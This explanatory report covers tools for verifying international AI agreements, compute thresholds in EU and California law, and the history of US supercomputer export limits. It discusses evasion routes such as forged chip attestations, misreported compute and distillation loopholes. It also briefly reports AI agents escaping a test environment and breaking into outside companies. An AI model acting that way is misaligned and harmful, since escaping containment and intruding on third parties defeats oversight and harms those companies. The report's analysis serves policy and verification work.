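# Will AI verification tools built now fit the AI development of the future?

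## What AI verification must show and why its timing matters

Verification in international agreements means checking, without relying on trust, whether another party is keeping an agreed rule. Inspectors do this when they count missiles in their silos, and seismologists do it when they watch for tremors from nuclear tests. AI verification would let one government find out whether another is keeping to a limit on how it develops or uses AI systems. Rival governments have not yet agreed to limit how they develop AI, but researchers are designing verification tools and a small group of engineers has started building them, as Perrigo reported in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026).

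States want AI verification tools for a reason long familiar in arms control, which is that each side will restrain itself only if it can see the other doing so. A state that holds back its own AI programme while a rival presses on gives up an advantage and may be no safer, because an accident or a stolen model in the rival's country could do harm everywhere. The agreed rule might limit the size of new models, or require developers to test a model for help with weapons of mass destruction before releasing it widely. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the checking is the same in either case, because inspectors have to establish which models, data and code a developer actually used. Inspectors also have to do this without learning enough to steal them.

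### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the computation that sets or changes those weights. First, a developer runs huge quantities of text through the model, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a computer program or a proof, a scoring procedure rates them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs without changing its weights.

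The line between training and inference is less clear than those definitions suggest. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating attempts, which is inference, and the same chips can usually do both. This complicates any rule that would allow one and forbid the other, such as Plan A, a proposal to restrict data centres to running models.

Nobody can yet reliably tell whether an AI model is dangerous by examining the model itself, which would be the ideal form of inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief on the most capable general-purpose models, notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own systems, and that methods for interpreting a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to convince outsiders. Attention has therefore moved to computing hardware, for which the Board gives five reasons. Frontier models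 need enormous amounts of it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It fills large buildings, so outsiders can find it. Its capacity is measurable. Governments can withhold chips because, unlike data or algorithms, they cannot be copied and sent electronically, though the Board adds that this makes hardware contentious, since some countries already restrict exports. Finally, few firms are involved, and a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

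Training runs are usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a legal duty or a ban applies. The threshold is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the rule is really about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, acknowledges in its *Summary* of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart that training computation is a useful but imperfect guide to what a model can do. Baker and colleagues make a related point about verification. Even if inspectors proved that a run stayed under a given number of operations, that would not settle whether staying under it kept anyone safe.

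### Two tasks and six layers

Suppose a government declares a data centre with 20,000 AI chips and says the chips spent the spring answering customers' questions. Inspectors would first have to check that the declared models and outputs were produced as claimed and that any test results were genuine. They would then have to check for undeclared computing, by showing that the known chips had no unexplained hours and that the government had no hidden data centre or large, scattered collection of chips elsewhere. The second task is harder because it comes close to proving a negative.

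Baker and colleagues describe six ways of doing this work, drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews. They call them layers because each could verify compliance alone if fully built, and several together would compensate for one another's failures.

One layer consists of functions inside the chip. Some already exist for ordinary security reasons, such as secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting with unapproved software, and confidential computing, which isolates a computation from the machine's owner. A chip with such functions could keep a trace of its work and issue an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of what program it ran. In principle, this layer gives the clearest view and the smallest margin of error. But the verifying state has to trust a chip that somebody else designed and made, and that sits in a building the other side controls. MIRI's researchers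 warn that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from a current chip and forge its attestations. If existing chips prove too insecure, they will have to be replaced.

Two further layers use external devices attached to the chips. A network tap intercepts the data chips exchange so analysts can compare it with the declared work. This is promising because large training runs need very heavy traffic between chips. Both sides would vet the device. Engineers could fit some versions to chips already in service, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip.

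Analog sensors, such as power meters, work more like an audit. The operator records what the data centre ran. Inspectors rerun a sample of the recorded work on a separate cluster that both sides trust, which is called replay, and check whether the results match. They then add up all the declared work and compare the total with how much computing the chips could have done, judging by the power readings. A shortfall suggests that some computing went unreported. Neither check is ready. Researchers still need ways to catch code and data written to fool the replay, and good estimates of how efficiently a given cluster should run, because a cheater could hide forbidden work by claiming that the cluster runs inefficiently.

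The last three layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would protect and reward staff who report violations, formal interviews would check employees' answers for inconsistencies, and national intelligence agencies would continue their existing work. None of these layers requires an invention, but it is harder to say how well they would work. The success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people a violation requires and how loyal they are, and that of interviews depends on whether accomplices can lie without being detected. A government may also be unable to show others the evidence it gets from a spy.

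Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the chip functions and the attached devices until research makes substantial progress, while the methods based on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. The UN board found experts far apart on whether hardware could ever work for verification between states. Some suggested it could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought it impossible. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Chinese and Western researchers published in late November, still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need more research and testing.

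### Where matters stand in December 2026

The United States and China, whose agreement would matter most, are talking about AI and have reached understandings on its military use, but they have not agreed to limit its development. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Official talks lapsed for two years, until President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume them, Xiao writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

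A September summit in Washington between the US and China produced a communication channel for AI incidents and a date for a dialogue, but no major breakthrough (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The dialogue covers alerts about serious incidents and ways of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). It does not commit either country to slowing development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

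Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is hard to see how counting chips would help anyone check it. In the same week as the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The two leaders are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

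Pressure for something more has come from inside the industry. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition heavily pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on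 technical and institutional means of controlling the pace of automated AI development.

By early August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked for the ability to slow AI development, not for a slowdown itself, and they named no particular tool. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

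### The case that today's tools will not fit

Tools that are years from ready, for an agreement that nobody is negotiating, invite an obvious worry about wasted effort. Spelled out, the worry has four premises:

1. Verification tools rest on features of AI development as it is now.
2. Those features are changing.
3. An agreement that needs the tools may be years away.
4. Once governments reach one, nobody will be able to redesign the tools quickly.

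If all four hold, work done now may yield instruments that measure the wrong thing on the day somebody needs them.

The tools' specifications show that they depend on present conditions. Baker and colleagues confine their six layers to computing that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly to leave smaller projects alone. Most of the UN board's five reasons for watching hardware are facts about the current market and current methods, which could change. A developer who could do the same work with a few hundred chips, or with chips from an unknown factory, would be outside the scheme. Methods based on people are less vulnerable to such changes, since an employee can report a forbidden project whatever hardware it runs on, as long as employees still know what the project is.

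As for change, MIRI's researchers already name several developments that threaten the tools they describe, and the full list has five entries:

- Gains in algorithmic efficiency lower the amount of computation needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold lets more capable models through as time passes.
- Inference scaling, which means getting better results by spending more computation when a model runs, adds capability that a cap on training does not count.
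- Distributed training spreads one training run over several sites joined by ordinary network links, each of which may look too small to matter.
- Automated AI research, in which AI systems design, run and interpret the experiments, could speed up all the other changes and leave fewer people who know what a laboratory is doing.
- New kinds of chip, including some specialised for inference, may lack the functions that verifiers rely on or fall outside the definition of what they count.

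The claim that an agreement is years away fits the diplomatic record so far. While the current round of talks was being prepared, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the first meeting to produce no more than some basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. But the claim is a weak forecast. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 each led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, in the first case between bitter rivals. An AI disaster, or a near miss, could do the same next year. The tools would then suit the AI of the day well enough, but they would be unfinished. The argument depends only on the date being unpredictable.

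The premise that redesign is slow is the most disputed. It is strongest for anything inside a chip, because the UN board estimates that sophisticated on-chip verification would take a few years to develop and to install across enough of the world's computing. A long lead time is a reason to start early, but also a reason to fear starting with the wrong design. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, favors starting early, arguing that without groundwork governments will either fail to coordinate or have to fall back on much worse methods.

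Others doubt that verification needs a long lead time. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely hard to hide from inspectors who examined companies' digital records, worked on site, checked the hardware and questioned staff. The inspectors could also change what they looked for as the technology changed. MIRI's researchers agree that physical inspections could begin almost at once with existing technology, but note that inspectors need access to the buildings, which requires a closer and more detailed agreement. The lead time therefore depends largely on how much access rivals would grant. A government that lets foreign inspectors walk through its data centres and read its records can do without most of the special hardware, but one that fears for its secrets will want sealed devices that reveal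 only whether it complied, which take years to build.

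## Training-compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and US law

Compute thresholds are the only tool in this field already in force, through laws in the European Union and California. Legislators wrote both laws to regulate companies, not to let rival states check on each other, and the companies do most of the measuring. But a treaty that capped training would also need a compute limit and rules for counting towards it, and its parties would eventually have to revise both.

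### What crossing the line triggers

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, because these could cause society-wide harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as one of them unless its provider, the company that puts it on the European market, can show otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

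The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can learn this before training begins, because companies set aside chips for a large run well in advance, and under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) they should estimate the total training compute at that stage.

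A provider can contest the classification with evidence such as benchmark scores. It cannot argue that its safeguards make a powerful model harmless, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of leading models. So the legal test is about capability, and the FLOP threshold determines whether the provider or the Commission has to act first.

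The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher. It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on reporting large training runs used the same figure, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Developers covered by the California law must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million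 must also publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The law does not give the state power to block a release.

### How developers count

A developer can count from its hardware. It multiplies the number of chips (N) by the seconds they ran (L), the most operations each chip can perform in a second (H) and the share of that peak the chips actually achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

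A data centre with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the EU's threshold in just under 12 days and California's in about 117. These figures use the assumptions in the Commission's worked examples, which are a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for each chip and 50% utilisation.

The other method starts from the model. For a standard language model that uses all its weights on every piece of text, training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. With P weights and D tokens:

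C ≈ 6 × P × D

One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion weights and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, far below either line.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that regulators require both estimates, since a large gap between them may point to misreporting. The Commission instead lets a provider use any method, as long as the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

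What belongs in the total is a harder matter than the multiplication. The Commission's general rule is that providers count all computation that adds to a model's capabilities before release. That takes in pre-training (the long first stage on huge quantities of text), later fine-tuning, and the work of generating private training material with another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts all 100. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning would seem to fall under the same rule. But the Commission lets providers leave out:

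- generating training data that is publicly accessible
- tests and evaluations
- exploratory experiments whose only product is what the researchers learned
- training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning.

California's definition is much shorter. It covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, and has no rule on discarded samples or distillation.

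These exclusions are defensible in a law that relies on companies' own records, but rivals would find them hard to verify. An inspector with power readings could estimate how much a cluster computed in a given week, but not whether it was running exploratory experiments, which the EU excludes, or generating private training data, which it counts. Distillation leaves a larger loophole, because a company could train a parent model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it in-house, and sell a smaller model whose own total stays under 10^25. The Commission could still designate the smaller model if it became aware of the case.

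A similar problem arises when a company modifies someone else's model. The company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the computation for its reasoning model R1 on training after pre-training. Another company could make an upgrade of that size to someone else's model and stay below the one-third threshold.

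### How many models are over the line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. The list starts with OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, and its largest entry is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26. It ends around mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published an equally careful count since. The present number must be much higher. In April 2026, tens more models looked likely to pass the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The Commission's unit for evaluating these models had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

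Epoch AI's method also shows how little an outsider can measure without help. Many developers no longer publish the size of their models or training data, so Epoch AI's researchers often had to estimate training computation from benchmark scores. For models whose training computation was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The researchers did not test this approach on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on how much computation the model uses while answering. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared training computation. This would identify some developers who under-report, but also any developer who had found a better algorithm.

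Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art (text at ai-act-law.eu). It can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary law that avoids reopening the Act itself. The Commission has been slow to use this power. In July 2025 it was planning to brief member states on an update, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), while France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold that would ease the burden on their own firms. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which draws on an internal note. In April the Commission had still not committed itself. In May its web page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described the threshold as "currently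 under review", and no new figure appears to have followed by early December.

### Efficiency pulls the line two ways

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability, such as expert help in designing a pathogen, takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that better algorithms and data reduce the required compute by two-thirds every year. After t years, the requirement is 10^26 / 3^t FLOP, which falls to 10^25 after about 2.1 years and to 10^24 after about 4.2. Under these assumptions, a developer could train a model with the capability and stay below California's threshold almost immediately, and below the EU's from early 2029.

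The threefold rate is an estimate from 2024 and may no longer be accurate. If efficiency only doubles each year, a tenfold fall in the compute a capability needs takes 3.3 years. If efficiency grows fivefold each year, it takes 1.4 years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), cites a fourfold yearly fall in the cost of training a model at GPT-4's level, but part of that comes from better chips. Cheaper chips let more developers afford the operations a capability needs, but don't reduce the number of operations.

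Better algorithms do not necessarily let small developers catch up with large ones, because a company with a hundred times its rival's computation can apply the same improved algorithm to a run a hundred times larger. Erben and colleagues note that the industry has tended to put its savings into bigger models instead of spending less. If this pattern holds, the largest developers will usually reach a new capability first, and a threshold set close to the largest runs will still identify the models most likely to have surprising capabilities. But the threshold will not keep a known dangerous capability out of reach, because other developers will later achieve it with far fewer operations.

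Training compute has become a less reliable guide even to which models are at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than the model before it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* On that estimate, a regulator who ranked OpenAI's models by pre-training compute alone would have placed GPT-5 below the older model.

So it matters what a threshold is for. If the aim is to watch the frontier, the line has to rise with the largest runs. If the aim is to contain one level of capability, it has to fall as efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects, in its middle scenario, that the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year until 2030. Starting both lines at 10^26 FLOP gives these figures:

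| Years from now | Line that keeps pace with the largest runs | Line that stays at one level of capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 4 | 4.5 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^24 |

After two years, the lines differ by a factor of almost 200. No single threshold can serve both purposes for long, even if both growth rates are somewhat wrong.

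### Computation that moves out of training

Efficiency gains don't change what training-compute thresholds count, but inference scaling does. Ord distinguishes between extra inference that developers use after release and extra inference they use during training.

Training thresholds exclude the computation used for inference after release. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in the computation used on a task improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which is below both legal thresholds, could perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 if its user applied 10,000 times as much computation to each answer. By early 2025 OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

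Ord also describes the limits of extra inference. It helps most with problems that take many steps and have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and with many techniques, adding more computation eventually helps little. It is also expensive. A developer who uses 100 times as much inference per task can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model on the same chips, so using a small model this way on a large scale still requires many chips, which inspectors could look for. The exception is a user with one very important task, who doesn't need scale and may not care about the cost.

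Counting inference compute toward the legal threshold would not be a simple fix, because the total would then depend on what each customer asked for, and the same model could be below the threshold one day and above it the next. Ord describes thresholds as regulating dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses of them. He considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but concedes that it would make the rule more complicated and less clear-cut.

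His bleakest scenario for thresholds also assumed that pre-training would stall at about GPT-4's scale. That has not happened everywhere, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 used more than 20 times GPT-4's total training compute. Training compute is still informative, though less so than when legislators chose the thresholds.

When developers run inference during training, they can use the results to improve the model's weights. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a clear example. It started with an untrained model that chose moves roughly at random. In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself. It chose each move with a search that ran the model thousands of times, so it played better than the model could alone. The developers then trained the model to predict the search's choices and used the improved model to guide the next round. Developers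 of language models can do something similar by generating many proofs or programs and training on the correct ones. Ord thinks this might only restart the ordinary growth of training runs, or it might let capabilities grow explosively.

A regulator who counted only the operations that change weights would miss much of this work. The EU's rule on privately generated data does cover it, so an honest provider would report a higher total. But the rounds make it unclear where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, yet it excludes the compute used to train a parent model in distillation, even where parent and student are the same model. A provider could therefore argue that every earlier round was the training of a parent. An inspector would also have to distinguish inference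 that serves customers from inference that produces training data, which is the central difficulty for Plan A too.

### Replies: moving the line, or measuring something else

Erben and colleagues would counter this drift by updating the threshold regularly. They would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and have the enforcement authority review it twice a year with technical experts, considering how many models it covers, how capable recent models are and how fast efficiency is improving. They also suggest that the threshold could adjust automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Either approach would aim to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they advise against trying to track a fixed level of capability.

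The change to 10^26 would have cut the 33 models on Epoch AI's list to two, plus any of the eight for which it gives no figure. A threshold at a tenth of Grok-3's total would have kept six, plus any of the same eight. Either number would suit a small office, but it would soon grow. Epoch AI's middle projection is about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (plausibly 10 to 80) and over 200 by the start of 2030. California can expect the same growth in the number of models its law covers. Its Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

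Experts disagree on whether the threshold should rise or fall. The law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out that a higher threshold would fit the EU's drive to lighten regulation, while a lower one would recognise what DeepSeek had achieved with less computation. The choice depends on whether the threshold is meant to track the most advanced models or to cover all models above a fixed level of capability. The AI Act leans towards the first. The Commission says in its guidelines that "the most advanced models" does not refer to a fixed level of capability.

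The Act's own standard is capability, so capability tests could in principle replace the FLOP count, which is a proxy for it. But a test needs a trained model, whereas a developer can estimate computation before training starts. The Commission also expects outside evaluators to use inconsistent methods at first. It appears to have given capability tests less attention, since LexisNexis lists the criteria for systemic risk among the items the Commission de-prioritised for 2026. Between rival states, the obstacle is access, because a serious test of a model's abilities means letting the other side use it, perhaps for weeks, while counting chip-hours reveals little about how the model works.

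A rule can also apply to the company instead of the model. California already does this in part, by imposing its heavier duties only on developers above a revenue threshold. A firm that spends billions on AI is easy to identify whether it uses its compute for pre-training, reinforcement learning or inference, and a duty on the whole firm would also cover models it doesn't release. This is probably the most durable fix for domestic law. But it would miss a small firm with an unusually efficient method, and it would work poorly in a treaty, where the developer of concern may be a military laboratory with no revenue or published accounts.

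The Joint Research Centre study's solution, a threshold that follows the largest training run, works well for deciding who must file reports. As a treaty ceiling it would limit nothing, because it would rise whenever somebody trained a larger model. A treaty meant to prevent developers from reaching a particular capability would need the falling threshold in the table, and each cut would make it harder to police. At 10^24 FLOP, a developer with 250 H100s could finish a forbidden run in about three months, on a cluster far smaller than the ones inspectors now plan to watch. Each cut would also need the consent of governments that knew how it would affect their own laboratories. Even in the EU, where a single authority has the legal power to change the threshold, that authority has spent well over a year considering whether to do so.

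## American export thresholds for supercomputers, 1991 to 2006

The United States restricted exports of powerful computers to keep them away from foreign work on nuclear weapons, codebreaking and advanced conventional arms. It raised the computing-power threshold for these controls seven times between 1994 and 2002, and in 2006 it abandoned the unit used to measure it. The threshold is the closest precedent for a limit set in units of computing power.

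### How the rule worked

Officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating, called composite theoretical performance, depended mainly on how fast a machine's processors could execute instructions and the length of the numbers they handled, and less on how quickly data moved inside the machine (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, *Building on the Basics*, 1995). The rating ignored software, so an exporter could calculate it from the hardware design without running a program.

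MTOPS measure a computer's speed, whereas the AI thresholds count the total operations in a training run. Speed was a suitable measure for many of the military uses in question, because tasks such as detecting submarines had to be done quickly.

In 1991 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to define a supercomputer as a machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more. Selling one abroad could require security safeguards as well as a licence. Depending on the destination, the safeguards might include round-the-clock surveillance, reviews of the computer's activity records or limits on who could use it.

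In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers of rising concern. Congress's audit office set out the rules in GAO's *Export Controls* (1998):

- Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence at any speed.
- Tier 2, which covered countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, which included China and Russia, needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and from 2,000 for buyers with links to the military or to weapons programmes.
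- Tier 4, for countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya, could receive almost nothing.

Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a sale needed a licence. For sales to China, they had to judge whether the buyer was civilian or military, sometimes without information that only the government had. The number of licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

Congress then tightened the rules, and from 1998 exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials had ten days to object and had to check on each machine after delivery. Even below the threshold, an exporter needed a licence if it knew the computer would be used in a nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programme, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*.

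### Seven increases in eight years

The table gives the general definition of a supercomputer until 1996, then the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3, which also applied to military buyers from August 2000. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. The last column counts calendar months from one date to the next.

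| Date announced or adopted | Limit in MTOPS | Months until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 32 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 23 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 42 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 7 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 5 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 51 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, doubling about every 13 months on average. But it rose in jumps, staying at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years and then increasing 27-fold in 30 months. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already described fixed supercomputer thresholds as obsolete and suggested indexing them, but the government kept setting each level by hand.

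### The lower bound of controllability

The Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a 1995 study to help them choose a new limit. In it, Goodman and colleagues reasoned that export controls made sense only if some important military problems required very fast computers, countries of concern were capable of working on those problems, and the computers had features that made control possible.

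They derived a lower bound from the last condition, defined as the speed of the fastest computer whose spread governments could not prevent at a tolerable cost. A limit below that bound would burden exporters and stop hardly anyone. How hard a computer was to control depended on its size and price, how many were in use, whether the maker sold it directly or through dealers, and whether a customer could add processors without the maker's help. They judged that the workstation-based machines they studied became uncontrollable about two years after they first shipped, once a second-hand market had formed.

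They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. They then looked for military uses that needed more speed than the lower bound. One group, of research and development uses, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. A useful limit had to lie between the lower bound and the least demanding of these uses, but by their forecast the lower bound would pass the starting points of both groups within about five years.

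The requirements would not rise to keep the gap open either, because better software tended to reduce the computing needed for a given problem, as it now does for a given AI capability. The controls could last only if new and more demanding military uses kept appearing.

GAO found little evidence for the lower bound. The study's criteria were vague, since it said tracking would become difficult somewhere between 200 units and several thousand. GAO also found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level their own study considered uncontrollable. The criticism of the evidence was fair, but the forecast that the lower bound would rise fast turned out to be about right.

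### Ordinary processors and clusters

In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected to sell one rated at 6,100 by the autumn. They also expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. The administration set the new export limit just above that, at 28,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched the rating of a popular type of server with 32 new Intel Itanium processors. By 2004 a typical new desktop computer was rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the threshold that defined a supercomputer in 1991.

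The limit therefore rose with the market, although the computing power needed for the military uses that justified it did not change. The law required the President to assess these uses for Congress whenever he raised the limit. A follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, had listed 172 military applications that ran on machines rated up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's report of August 2000 covered 22 of them. Of the 172, 47 ran on machines between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one, so this single increase put computers fast enough for all 47 under the limit. GAO also criticised the justification for the 190,000 MTOPS limit in *Export Controls* (2002) and for its successor in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

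Clusters were harder to control because the rule applied to single machines. By 2000, engineers had used parts that anyone could buy to link ordinary computers into clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost. A research centre in India, a tier 3 country, had already built a cluster. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective.

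The ratings overstated clusters' performance. Livermore's analysts thought clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading purpose-built parallel machines. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues had largely discounted clusters because the networks joining workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside more tightly coupled machines. Clusters therefore worked best on problems that split into nearly independent parts. Some military problems do not split that way, and some specialists GAO consulted thought controls on individual machines could still be effective for those.

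Customers could also upgrade a machine after delivery. *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, part of a 1999 report by a House committee, cites a Defense Department study warning that a buyer could order a computer rated below 7,000 MTOPS and later add processors rated below 2,000 without notifying anyone. Such upgrades may have been rare. When GAO asked government agencies in 1998 for cases in which a country of concern had illegally upgraded an American machine, they provided none.

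### The measure that replaced MTOPS

By 2000 the government's own computer experts considered MTOPS invalid, but the unit remained in use for more than five years. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but the law required him to keep them. The House voted 217 to 207 against repeal in May 2003.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) finally replaced MTOPS that April with a measure called adjusted peak performance. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on it the previous December. It counts only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. For a computer with n processors:

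APP = W1 × R1 + W2 × R2 + … + Wn × Rn

R is a processor's peak rate in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind found in traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the old formula overrated machines built from ordinary processors and sometimes required trade secrets to calculate.

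In one of the guide's worked examples, a server with four ordinary processors scores 0.00624. A cluster of these servers joined by Ethernet, a common and inexpensive type of network, has the same score however many servers it contains. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 processors of the same speed, joined by Cray's own network, scores about 1.6. That is about 256 times the score of an Ethernet cluster with the same number of processors.

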